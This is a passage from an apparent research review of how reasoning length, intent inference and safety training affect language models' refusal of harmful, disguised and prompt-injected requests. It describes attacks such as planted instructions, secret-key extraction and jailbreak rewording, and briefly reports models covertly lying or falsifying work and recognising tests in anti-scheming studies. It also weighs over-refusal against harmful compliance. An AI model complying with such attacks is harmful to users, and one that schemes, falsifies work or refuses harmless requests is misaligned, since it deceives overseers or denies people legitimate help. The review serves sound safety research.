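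By contrast, gpt-oss-20b at low effort usually failed to identify the harm at all. The requests and the models' safety training were different, and the traces probably differed in length too. A model that writes only a few dozen tokens has little room to mention a risk, let alone give reasons to dismiss it. With longer reasoning, the model may have recognised the harm in a larger share of the remaining failures.

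The 93.7% figure describes only the failures, so it doesn't show whether recognizing harm helps a model refuse. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests and answers 40, and that it mentions the harm in all 60 refusals and in 36 of the 40 answers. Then 90% of its failures follow a mention of the harm, but it also refuses 60 of the 96 requests whose harm it mentions and none of the other four. Recognizing the harm could therefore be necessary for this model to refuse, but not nearly sufficient.

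Evidence that models recognise harm can also come from outside the written reasoning. When Yong and Bach asked their models directly whether requests from a standard harmful set were safe, the models called them unsafe 95% to 99% of the time, but the same models complied with most requests from that set. *SafeDepth* (2026) found a similar mismatch between a model's internal activations and its answers. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, a probe on an intermediate layer indicated danger, but the model still gave a harmful answer.

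### Adding and removing an intent step

Counting mentions of intent is a weaker test than making the model consider intent, or stopping it from doing so, and seeing whether refusal changes. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues used the simplest method, a system prompt that asked models to consider the potential harm of the combined information before replying. Safe replies to inferred requests rose from 68% to 97% for gpt-oss-20b and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2. For GPT-4.1, which writes no thinking trace, they rose from 20% to 76%. Over-refusal on 100 harmless but sensitive questions also rose, from 4.7% to 11.7% for gpt-oss-20b and from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2, but it fell slightly for GPT-4.1, from 3.3% to 1.7%.

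GPT-4.1 therefore became much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones without writing any more reasoning. It could evidently already infer users' aims but didn't judge them unless prompted. Some of the benefit of high effort for gpt-oss-20b may likewise come from the model eventually considering whether the user's aim is harmful, which a single instruction can also prompt it to do.

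The same kind of instruction did much less for models with weaker safety training. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested distilled DeepSeek models and the s1 models. These models could label requests as harmful or benign almost perfectly, about as well as ordinary chat models, but without extra instructions they complied with most harmful requests. The researchers then told them to assess the harm first and not to comply if they found any. In a second version, the researchers wrote this assessment into the opening of the trace. The models still gave harmful answers at a substantial rate in both versions. One s1 model, asked for a sexist email about a colleague, wrote that this would be unethical and illegal, then produced the email because the user had asked for it.

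A step for inferring intent probably works only if the model has learned to act on the result. gpt-oss learned to refuse what its policy forbids, and a reminder to look for harm can trigger that behavior. The distilled models may lack a tendency to refuse that is strong enough to keep them from solving the problem they are given.

In and colleagues next trained the step in. They fine-tuned the models on about 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests, with traces in a fixed order. The model restates the request, says in one sentence whether it is harmful and why, and then either stops or solves the problem. They also trained versions with one part missing. These are the results for two distilled DeepSeek models, with harmful compliance averaged over six sets of requests:

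| Training traces | Harmful compliance, 7B | Harmful compliance, 8B | Over-refusal, 7B | Over-refusal, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 82.2% | 83.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| All parts | 14.3% | 4.8% | 31.6% | 14.0% |
| Without the harm assessment | 31.5% | 15.6% | 18.8% | 19.8% |
| Without the restatement | 1.7% | 1.6% | 20.4% | 14.0% |

Removing the intent assessment roughly doubled harmful compliance in the 7B model and tripled it in the 8B model. This comparison is the closest thing to a direct test of an intent step. The step clearly helped the 8B model, lowering both harmful compliance and over-refusal. In the 7B model it cut harmful compliance but raised over-refusal by 13 points, so that model may simply have refused more. Most of the improvement over the untrained models remained without the assessment, so it seems to have come mainly from the examples of refusal.

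The last row is some evidence against the idea that restating the request protects the model. Without the restatement, harmful compliance fell below 2%, and over-refusal was the same or lower. These models usually start solving a problem by restating it, so the result fits drift caused by the early tokens better than inference of intent.

The results also depended on the rest of the training set. With 500 harmless examples instead of 100, harmful compliance rose back to about 73% in both models, even though the traces still included the assessment. With 3,000 examples in total, over-refusal fell to 2.4% in both, while harmful compliance stayed at 10.4% and 4.7%. The assessment can therefore support accurate judgement, but only with suitable training examples. It also takes very little text. The trained models used an average of 69 tokens per request, a sixth to a tenth as many as models trained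 on an earlier safety dataset, and were far safer.

There is some evidence that stating the user's intent helps models judge whether a request is safe. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) trained small models to classify requests as safe or unsafe, using reasoning written by larger models. In 9 of 12 pairings of large and small models, the classifier was better when the reasoning stated the user's intent. But a classifier only has to judge requests, which the distilled DeepSeek models could already do. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) includes statements of intent in more general training, using reasoning traces that cover the user's intent, then relevant knowledge, then the consequences of answering. Any benefit from these traces could come as much from the later parts as from the statement of intent.

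### Why a mention of intent is weak evidence

If a model writes "this looks like a plan for identity theft" and then refuses, the trace alone doesn't show whether the sentence caused the refusal. It may have, but a blatant request makes both the sentence and the refusal more likely, and a high-effort setting might do the same. The model may also have been going to refuse from its first token, in which case the sentence reflects the outcome without contributing to it.

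What counts as a mention of intent also matters. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark that labels individual sentences in traces, distinguishes asking about the user's intent from settling on a charitable reading in order to comply. Counting every sentence about intent would combine the two, although the first may lead to a refusal and the second is an excuse for answering.

Sometimes a trace is unsafe but the answer is safe, or the other way round. In the 2025 assessment of R1, 33.2% of its answers to one set of disguised requests were safe, but only 18.9% of the traces were. Some traces contained harmful detail before the model refused. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, measured disagreement in both directions. They counted a trace as safe if the model recognised the harm and used that to refuse or redirect,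 or if the whole trace was harmless. For gpt-oss-20b, trace and answer disagreed on none of the requests in one benchmark and 5.8% in another. For a distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, they disagreed on 26.2% and 20.2%. The more common mismatch was an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer. If the trace never recognises the harm, written recognition can't explain the refusal. *Chain of Risk* (2026) also describes safer traces followed by unsafe answers, including a fairly innocuous trace about a fictional game that led to usable harmful instructions.

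Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, show that models can behave similarly while giving very different written reasons. They trained versions of gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of written principles, including one against causing harm. Then they applied reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers to requests disguised in a particular way, both to these models and to the original gpt-oss-20b. By the end, all of them gave harmful answers at about the same rate. In 92% of those answers, the models with principles had first argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a weapon was only a small one. The original model did this in 34%, and often treated the request as an ordinary technical problem. Because it reached the same rate mostly without such excuses, their presence in the other models' traces doesn't show that they caused the compliance.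 A reminder of the principles, in the prompt or at the start of the trace, also did not bring harmful answers back to near their earlier level.

Resampling is a better way to find out whether a sentence matters. In Ana's case, an experimenter could replace "this is a surprise party" with a neutral sentence and resample from there. If the assistant declines just as often, that sentence was not needed. But the assistant might infer the party again later, because the messages are still in the prompt. The experimenter would have to remove any sentence that repeats the inference before concluding that the inference made no difference.

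## Experiments that turn the amount of thinking up or down

A trace can show that a model noticed a harmful aim, but testing whether more thinking changes refusal requires varying the amount of thinking. OpenAI published the first large study of this kind in January 2025. Zaremba and colleagues had o1-preview and o1-mini, both long since replaced, do different amounts of reasoning and counted how often an attacker got the response they wanted. They also varied the strength of the attacks and did not train either model to resist them.

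### Clear rules and loopholes

In the simplest tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in the prompt. An attacker who controlled that passage tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or seven times the correct answer. In another task, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to output a particular word. At any strength of attack on the arithmetic tasks, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. In most of the web-page settings, it reached zero.

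Attack success did not always fall steadily as reasoning increased. The seven-times attack also failed when the model reasoned very little, apparently because the model couldn't work out what the attacker wanted. The attack succeeded more often with a little more reasoning, before its success fell at much higher amounts. Extra reasoning can therefore help a model follow a planted instruction before it helps the model recognize that it shouldn't.

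Requests for harmful information gave a different result. An automated attacker had up to 25 attempts to obtain information on a forbidden topic and could reword the request freely. It usually needed only a few attempts, however much the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the policy and the grading. Much of the information also had legitimate uses, so the attacker could find a wording that the policy did not clearly forbid, and the model could answer without breaking its rules. The grader still counted the attack as a success because it compared the answer with the original harmful request.

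Extra reasoning did help against some attacks on harmful topics. The models' resistance to a fixed collection of known attacks rose almost steadily with more reasoning. Forty human testers, who did not know how much reasoning the model was using, needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get a violation from o1-preview at the lowest of five levels and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between differed little (15.6 to 16.8). When the testers reused prompts that had worked at other levels, 36% succeeded at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. More reasoning apparently makes any particular attack less likely to work, but a persistent attacker can still find one that does.

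Because of this split, Zaremba and colleagues say that extra thinking helps with only the last of their four conditions for a safe response, applying a known rule to an unfamiliar case. The arithmetic tasks guarantee the other three, because markers separate the attacker's text from the rest and the prompt includes the rule. When a policy is vague, more thinking can't supply the missing rule needed to settle the case.

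The comparison is loose, however, because the two kinds of task also differ in their graders and in what the attacker may change.

### Forced budgets in open models

OpenAI said little about how it varied the amount of reasoning, and outsiders could not repeat the experiment on the same models. In July 2025, Wu, Xiang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including distilled DeepSeek models (*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*). They used budget forcing to vary the length of the reasoning traces from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

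Longer reasoning budgets helped in two tasks where the prompt stated the rule. In the first, the model had to ignore instructions planted in the data it was working on, and QwQ-32B succeeded about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. In the second, it had to keep a secret key from the user, and its success rate rose from about 60% to 80%. The budget made little difference on directly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget.

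The pattern OpenAI found therefore does not depend on OpenAI's own training. The two improvements are also evidence against attention dilution, at least for rules in the prompt, because the models obeyed the rule more often with 16,000 tokens of reasoning between the rule and the answer than with 100. However, the models may have restated the rule in their reasoning.

Wu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning didn't help with harmful requests because such requests are ambiguous. But their own example, a request for simple steps to rob a bank, is hardly ambiguous. The models may instead have had no rule to apply, since the distilled DeepSeek models, at least, had no documented training on a safety policy. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the tasks with clear rules were also the ones with the rule in the prompt.

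### Harm in the trace itself

Wu and colleagues then scored the traces instead of the answers, and the benefit of longer reasoning reversed. A trace failed if it contained the planted instruction's output, the secret, or harmful content, regardless of the final answer. For a distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, the pass rate on the planted-instruction test fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. On harmful requests, the models' pass rates fell by 20 to 40 percentage points.

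Simple probability can produce such a reversal, just as it gives an excuse more chances to appear in a longer trace. If each step of reasoning has a chance $p$ of introducing something harmful, $n$ steps are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one contains something harmful is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000 per token (an invented figure), this chance is 1% after 100 tokens, 10% after 1,000 and 80% after 16,000. It rises even if the model becomes no more inclined to cause harm as it thinks. Even if the risk per token falls, the chance that the trace contains something harmful can't go down, because later reasoning doesn't delete what the model has already written. But the model can still reconsider and refuse in its final answer, so the same extra thinking can make traces worse and answers better.

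But a constant risk is only a rough description. If 10% of traces fail within 100 tokens, the formula predicts that 80% will fail within about 1,500 and practically all within 16,000. The pass rates on harmful requests fell much less than this. The risk probably differs greatly between requests or is concentrated in certain parts of the trace.

Whether a bad trace matters depends on who can see it and what the attacker wants. Someone who plants instructions in a document usually wants the model to act on them, so it does little damage if the model only considers them in its trace. But a visible trace can reveal a secret key, or contain harmful instructions that a reader can use even if the model's answer is a refusal. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic hide the raw traces, but this doesn't help if the model can call tools while it reasons, because later reasoning can't undo a call that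 has already taken effect. Wu and colleagues simulated such tools and found that Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls 100% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 87% of the time with 8,000.

### Cutting traces short

The benefit of more thinking had already looked doubtful in February 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI's study. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested six distilled DeepSeek models in four modes. In the first three, the models reasoned as usual, skipped the trace, or started from a one-sentence trace saying they could answer without much thought. In the fourth, whenever a model was about to end its trace, the researchers made it continue, until they had done so ten times or the trace had reached 10,000 tokens. The table gives the share of safe responses from three of the models. The plain requests come from the StrongReject benchmark and the disguised ones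 from WildJailbreak.

| Model and requests | No trace | One sentence | Usual trace | Forced longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, plain | 99.7% | 94.2% | 36.4% | 42.2% |
| 7B, disguised | 89.2% | 64.0% | 49.6% | 52.0% |
| 14B, plain | 99.7% | 99.4% | 42.8% | 73.2% |
| 14B, disguised | 97.6% | 81.2% | 54.8% | 57.6% |
| 70B, plain | 99.7% | 99.7% | 55.3% | 86.9% |
| 70B, disguised | 98.8% | 94.8% | 67.2% | 73.6% |

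In every row, the models were least safe with their usual reasoning trace. Both less thinking and more thinking made them safer, so a single correlation between length and safety would misdescribe these models.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The judge assessed the trace and the answer together, and a response without a trace has less text that could be unsafe. When Jiang and colleagues scored the two parts separately, 22.4% of responses to plain requests combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer. But skipping the trace also made the answers safer. With a trace, 36.5% of answers were unsafe, compared with at most 5% of responses without one.

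The improvement from forced thinking is harder to explain. A longer trace should have scored worse by the arithmetic above, unless the judge overlooked harmful passages in so much text. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the extra length lets the model reflect on where its reasoning is heading. If so, the reflection doesn't improve its reasoning in general. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) forced distilled DeepSeek models to continue in a similar way, and their mathematics scores almost always fell. In the smallest model, average traces on competition problems grew from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens while accuracy steadily fell. The word "Wait", which Jiang and colleagues could insert at each forced continuation, may simply prompt the model to reconsider whether to answer.

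Without intervention, the same models' unsafe responses were longer than their safe ones. OpenAI's data contain a similar contradiction. Asking o1 to reason more made attacks less successful on average, but at a given setting, attacks were usually more successful in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in the typical case. Zaremba and colleagues think the model had got stuck in unproductive loops in these cases. In both studies, the correlation between length and safety alone would wrongly suggest that making models reason longer makes them less safe.

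In March 2026, *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* examined shorter traces more closely by capping those of three distilled DeepSeek models at lengths from 1,024 tokens down to single digits. On plain requests, harmful compliance fell almost steadily as the cap tightened. On disguised requests, it stayed high down to about 32 tokens and then dropped sharply. The paper's figure plots the attack success rate, which rises with trace length, although the appendix describes this as a positive correlation between trace length and "safety robustness", which sounds like the opposite result.

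All three models were safest with thinking off. Turning it off reduced the 7B model's harmful compliance from 70.9% to 3.1% on plain requests and from 79.6% to 24.8% on disguised requests, but it also lowered the model's score on competition mathematics from 50.0% to 19.3%.

Attention dilution can't explain a change within the first 32 tokens. In the earlier example, where each token of a 50-token request scores 2 higher than each thinking token, the request would still get 92% of a head's attention after 32 thinking tokens. Drift from the early tokens fits better, since a sentence or two of ordinary problem-solving seems to be enough to produce the change. The model might also write an excuse in 32 tokens, but it would have to be short.

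It is less clear why these models refuse so well without a reasoning trace. They may rely on refusal training from before the distillation. That makes sense for the 70B model, which DeepSeek built from a chat model. But the 7B model, which started as a mathematics model, refuses almost as reliably.

### Training the decision before the thinking

The same researchers used the models' behaviour with thinking off to train their behaviour with thinking on. Their method, PreSafe, has two stages. First, they recorded which requests a safer model refused. In one version, the safer model was the same model with thinking off. They then trained a small classifier to predict those refusals from the request alone.

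In the second stage, they attached a temporary layer to the reasoning model. This layer reads the hidden states for the prompt, before the trace begins, and outputs a probability of refusal. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}.$$

The first term trains the model to refuse harmful requests directly and to reason as usual on harmless ones. The second term, weighted by the constant $\lambda$, penalises any gap between the layer's probability and the classifier's. This pushes the model to represent the decision before it starts to think. After training, the researchers discard the layer and the classifier.

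| 7B model, thinking on | Harmful compliance, plain | Harmful compliance, disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.0% | 64.4% |
| First term only ($\lambda = 0$) | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| Both terms | 5.4% | 18.8% |

Ordinary training on refusals accounts for most of the improvement on plain requests, while the early decision accounts for most of it on disguised requests. Because the comparison changes only one part of the training, it is interventional evidence that a decision before the reasoning trace can prevent harmful answers. It doesn't show the effect of long reasoning on such a decision, because the trained model tends to refuse harmful requests without reasoning about them.

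The 7B model kept most of its mathematical ability under the full method, scoring 46.0% on competition problems. However, the share of 500 harmless requests it refused rose from 4.0% to 11.4%. The paper doesn't report this rate for the version with only the first term, so the early decision may have made the model better at recognising disguised harm or just more likely to refuse in general.

### Longer traces after safety training

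Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, found that longer reasoning made two small models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, safer. Earlier training had taught both models to reason for roughly as many tokens as the prompt requested. They had learned mathematics and science but little about safety. Balaji and colleagues trained them further on Jiang and colleagues' collection of safe traces and answers, using a reward that combined a safety score with a penalty for missing the target length. Target lengths ranged from almost zero to about 4,000 tokens.

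The trained models gave more safe responses as the target rose from 512 to 3,600 tokens. The test had only 60 harmful requests, and even the improved models were far from safe. At 512 tokens, about 40% of responses were safe before the model's weights were compressed, and only 10% were safe after the strongest compression.

This looks like evidence that safety training reverses the effect of length, but the study has no results with thinking turned off or with traces under 512 tokens. It therefore doesn't show whether a very short trace would have been safer still, as it was in the distilled DeepSeek models.

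### Why the results conflict

The studies may disagree on the direction of the effect partly because they tested different ranges of length. In the capped DeepSeek traces, harm rose over roughly the first thousand tokens, whereas Balaji and colleagues mostly tested longer traces. Jiang and colleagues' results from four modes suggest that one model could show both effects, with safety falling at first and partly recovering later. But the range of lengths would not explain why Wu and colleagues found little change between 100 and 16,000 tokens, while the capped DeepSeek models became less safe on plain requests over part of that range. The studies also used different requests and judges, and the choice of judge can change the results a great deal. In the PreSafe paper, the untrained 8B model's rate of harmful compliance on StrongReject was 52.9% according to one judge and 32.3% according to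 another.

How an experiment changes reasoning length also matters. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret words such as "some" and "or", bases its claims about the amount of thinking only on capped traces and comparisons by length. It treats thinking switches and effort levels separately because they change more than length. By that standard, the very low harmful compliance with thinking off may come partly from the different mode rather than the shorter trace.

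Safety training is another likely reason. Longer thinking helped the o1 models on many tasks, and it helped Balaji and colleagues' safety-trained models. In Fu and colleagues' tests with long documents, gpt-oss also gave more safe responses at higher reasoning effort. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this idea more directly by comparing models that differed in how well they initially resisted attacks. The more robust models gained more from extra computation. But the attacks were gradient-based, so the results may not apply well to refusal of ordinary harmful requests.

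Training can't be the whole explanation, because studies of a single model family disagree too. When Mao and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models 2,000 disguised requests, turning thinking on raised the rate of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% in the 8B model, from 32.3% to 35.6% in the 14B model and from 30.9% to 41.5% in the 32B model. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer and made only the smallest and largest riskier. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), thinking changed the rate of non-compliance by at most 1.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The effect in Qwen3 evidently depends on which requests the researchers chose and how they scored the replies.

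The clarity of the rule seems to explain more. Extra thinking helped models follow clear rules in the prompt, both in OpenAI's models and in small open models trained very differently. With harmful requests, where the model had to rely on what it had learned, extra thinking sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. This is still a comparison between different tasks, since none of these studies varied the clarity of a single rule.

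Most of these experiments measure only one kind of error. None of the five main studies measured over-refusal at different lengths of reasoning. The DeepSeek models' low compliance with harmful requests when thinking was off could therefore reflect either good judgement or a general tendency to refuse.

*PowerBench* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on requests that would shift power and on a set of control requests. Compared with no reasoning, the odds of refusal were 0.31 times as high at the first effort level above minimal and 0.21 times as high at the second. A model that refused half of the requests without reasoning would therefore refuse about 24% at the first level and 17% at the second. As with the older models, fewer refusals could mean less caution or fewer mistaken refusals.

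Ri and colleagues measured both how often models comply with harmful prompts and how often they refuse harmless ones, using 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts and 32 replies to each prompt with thinking on and off. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where it changed, no model consistently improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both kinds of request, while gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more of both. Thinking mostly changed how readily these four models refused, with little sign that it helped them tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

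## Training experiments on what extra thinking depends on

More thinking made some models safer and others less safe, possibly because they had learned different things in training. Researchers can test this by changing a model's training and comparing the old and new versions. Ideally they would also vary how long each version thinks, but few studies do both. Many of these experiments build on a 2024 study of chat models that wrote no thinking trace.

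### Refusals a few tokens deep

Qi and colleagues compared Llama and Gemma chat models with their base models, the versions before safety training. They showed both versions a harmful request $x$ and the first $k-1$ tokens of a harmful answer, $y_{<k}$, and measured how much their predictions for the next token differed. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

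where the sum runs over every possible next token $v$. It is zero if the two versions make identical predictions. Suppose, as an invented example, that safety training raises the chance of opening with a refusal from 20% to 99%, but raises the chance of turning back at the fiftieth token only from 5% to 6%. If refusing and continuing are the only options, the divergence is about 1.54 at the first token and 0.001 at the fiftieth. The real models showed this pattern on 330 harmful requests, with a high divergence over the first few tokens and a much lower one afterwards.

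Such shallow training works because a base model can already continue a refusal. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. According to the mathematical analysis in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), once a refusal has begun, the rest is so predictable that training on the later tokens hardly changes the model's parameters. Longer refusals would therefore not teach a model to refuse later in a text. For that, it needs examples in which it has to change course.

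Qi and colleagues wrote such examples, in which the reply can start with part of a harmful answer before breaking off into a refusal. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 of them, mixed with ordinary harmless requests. The refusal came at once in half of the cases and after 1 to 100 harmful tokens in the rest. Before this training, the model gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when its reply started with five harmful tokens, and 57.0% of the time with forty. Afterwards the rates were 2.8% and 4.5%. Training also increased the model's divergence from the base model at later tokens, and only slightly lowered its score on a test of general helpfulness.

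This experiment changed the training directly, so it is evidence that training can extend refusal beyond the opening words. However, the new model also had more safety training than the old one, and forty tokens is very short compared with a thinking trace.

Applying this to reasoning models is an inference, which can be called the length-mismatch explanation. Under this explanation, models drift from the early tokens because safety training uses short replies, while training on mathematics and code teaches them to produce long traces.

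### Divergence along a thinking trace

Two recent papers repeated the divergence measurement on models that reason about safety before they answer. One of them, *SAVeR²* (2026), trained a reasoning model with rewards for safety reasoning and found that its divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the trace and answer on safety prompts but stayed low on general prompts. So safety training doesn't have to be shallow, at least when it includes reasoning.

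The model in *ShallowDefend* (2026) writes an assessment of the conversation, then a token that states its decision, then a reply. The versions with and without safety training diverged throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and the divergence then gradually disappeared. When the researchers overwrote the decision, some replies became safer and others less safe. This resembles shallow alignment because the reply still depends on an early commitment, although the commitment now comes after some reasoning.

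High divergence shows only that training changed the model's predictions at a given position. The change might make refusal more likely there or affect the style of the reasoning. Neither measurement tests whether a model trained only on short refusals becomes unsafe because its traces are long.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* gives better evidence about the amount of data, because its method deepened the effect of safety training mainly by reordering the examples. The models also became better at refusing after a harmful opening. Deeper safety training therefore doesn't necessarily require more data, though the measurements stop at position 128.

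### Teaching the policy text

Deliberative alignment changes both what a model learns about safety and where in its output it learns it. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI used the procedure for its o-series models. OpenAI started with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, with no safety data. For each training request, it put the relevant part of the safety policy in the system prompt and had the model write a reasoning trace and an answer. A second model, given the policy, filtered out poor examples. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining examples.

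The traces still cite the deleted rules, so the model has to learn the rules to reproduce the traces. The second stage is reinforcement learning with a judge that can see the policy.

OpenAI also tested what each of the two training stages contributed. According to the paper's introduction, as reproduced in the Chinese-language commentary *LLMs之o3*, training on the example traces gave the model a strong tendency to reason about safety, and reinforcement learning refined that reasoning. This fits the idea that thinking helps by giving the model room to recall the policy, since the model learns the policy's content in the first stage. But the example traces also contain many careful refusals, which might help even without any rules. Separating these explanations would require training a second model on equally many traces that reach the same decisions without citing a policy.

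o1 refused more malicious requests than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while wrongly refusing fewer harmless ones, which shows better judgement and not just more caution. This headline result is weaker evidence about the cause, because the models differed in much more than their safety training. *On Deliberative Alignment*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that more thinking made o1 somewhat better and that people had designed the test attacks for models without this kind of training.

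Two other studies test the role of the rules somewhat more directly. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* compared training on direct refusals with training on reasoning that follows written guidelines. Models trained on direct refusals relied on superficial shortcuts, and those trained on guideline-based reasoning did much better against unfamiliar attacks. But this comparison added rules and reasoning together, so it can't separate their effects. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) had a model reason about written specifications without changing its training. The reasoning had three steps, covering desired behaviour, safety and a final revision. Removing any step made the results worse, and keeping only one brought little improvement. If the model already has the specification available, the extra steps can't be helping it recall the rules, so they probably help it apply them.

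#### What the students keep from before

A smaller model that learns safety reasoning from a larger one can keep some of its earlier behavior. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* used seven reasoning models as teachers and six chat models as students. A safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some harmful answers, even after reinforcement learning.

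These failures were often inconsistent. For many requests that a student had answered harmfully, more than half of eight sampled replies were safe. The harmful replies also diverged less from what the student's base model would have written than the safe ones did. The researchers therefore selected the reply in each set of eight whose final hidden state least resembled the base model's. This reduced harmful compliance by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but also somewhat reduced general ability. After reinforcement learning, the same selection reduced harmful compliance by 22% to 48%.

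So a model can learn to deliberate about safety and still sometimes fall back on behaviour from before the training. That could be why extra thinking helps on some attempts but not others. But the study averages the divergence over the whole prompt and reply, so it doesn't show whether the fallback is more common late in a long trace.

Later training can also undo some of the benefit. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* taught o3 and o4-mini rules against covert actions, such as lying or falsifying work. These actions became much rarer but did not disappear, and further training for capabilities reduced the improvement. Part of the improvement probably came from the models recognising that they were in a test.

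### When robustness has to come first

*Get RICH or Die Scaling*, first released in October 2025 and revised in 2026, varied both the training and the amount of thinking in models that read images as well as text. Its Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) is that extra computation protects a model better when the model's training data resemble the components of the attacked input. The idea is that a model can follow a rule on a manipulated input only if it can still interpret that input.

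The clearest comparison uses InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model built around gpt-oss-20b. The researchers trained its vision encoder, the part that turns an image into vectors for the language model, to give stable results on manipulated images. They then used budget forcing to make the model think for different lengths before it classified 200 such images. Longer reasoning, up to thousands of tokens, improved accuracy significantly with the retrained encoder but little with the original one. For an image of a weevil, the retrained model's reasoning noted the characteristic snout 28 times. The original model's reasoning mentioned the snout four times and described it as absent, and the model gave the wrong answer.

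A separate experiment tested the effect of stating a rule in the prompt. Three models were given an image containing text that the attacker wanted them to repeat, and the attacker also altered the image to make this more likely. The researchers measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model assigns the attacker's text a lower probability. A rule against being influenced by text in the image raised the loss considerably for the model with the most training on attacked images, made little difference for the model with some such training, and made the model with none easier to attack. In every case, the reply already began with a description that obeyed the rule, so rule-following text alone was not enough to protect the model.

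The evidence for a general law is less clear. When the same three models wrote out some reasoning before classifying attacked images, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.5% in the model not trained on attacks, from 56.0% to 65.5% in the intermediate one, and from 62.0% to 73.0% in the most robust. Only the last two gains were statistically significant, but the intermediate model's gain exceeded that of the model not trained on attacks by only six images out of 200. Some InternVL versions trained more strongly against attacks also gained less from longer reasoning. The researchers suggest that the training had already provided most of the benefit.

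This applies better to refusing disguised harmful requests, where the model may misread what the user wants, than to refusing plain ones. An attack on an image can destroy the information that the reasoning needs. One model without special training described a manipulated picture of a bird as a person swimming, and no amount of thinking about that description would identify the bird. A plain harmful request, however, reaches the model intact. The distilled DeepSeek models, for instance, could label requests as harmful almost perfectly but still complied with most of them, and more robust perception wouldn't fix that.

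The results suggest that extra thinking can only use what earlier training has made available. At higher reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b became much safer on harmful requests hidden in long documents. InternVL, which contains a version of gpt-oss-20b, gained little from longer thinking about manipulated images until its encoder changed. The encoder's training involved no long thinking traces, so in that setting, at least, InternVL had lacked something other than practice at reasoning for longer.

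### Long, short and templated safety reasoning

If long traces are unsafe because safety training is too short, long examples of safety reasoning might seem the obvious remedy. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, compared several kinds of examples. They fine-tuned three distilled DeepSeek models and Qwen3-14B on 1,000 safe responses to disguised harmful requests, plus 100 responses to harmless ones. Only the safe responses differed between versions:

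- The default traces came from DeepSeek-R1 without special instructions.
- For the safety-aware traces, a prompt told R1 to look for risks.
- The improved traces came from a stricter prompt, which also told R1 to refuse at once and not to look for other ways to fulfil the request.
- GPT-4o wrote the short traces, which give a brief reason for refusing.
- GPT-4o also wrote the templated traces, which check the request against eight categories of harm.
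- The last version had an empty trace followed by a fixed refusal.

The table averages results over the four models. Harmful compliance is measured on 50 harmful questions, asked plainly and with two kinds of disguise, and over-refusal is measured on 150 harmless requests that look risky.

| Safety examples | Average length of example, tokens | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
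| No extra training | – | 58.8% | 2.0% |
| Default | 566 | 40.8% | 1.9% |
| Safety-aware | 435 | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Improved | 397 | 5.7% | 7.5% |
| Short | 155 | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Templated | 176 | 4.2% | 9.4% |
| Empty trace | 17 | 31.5% | 4.8% |

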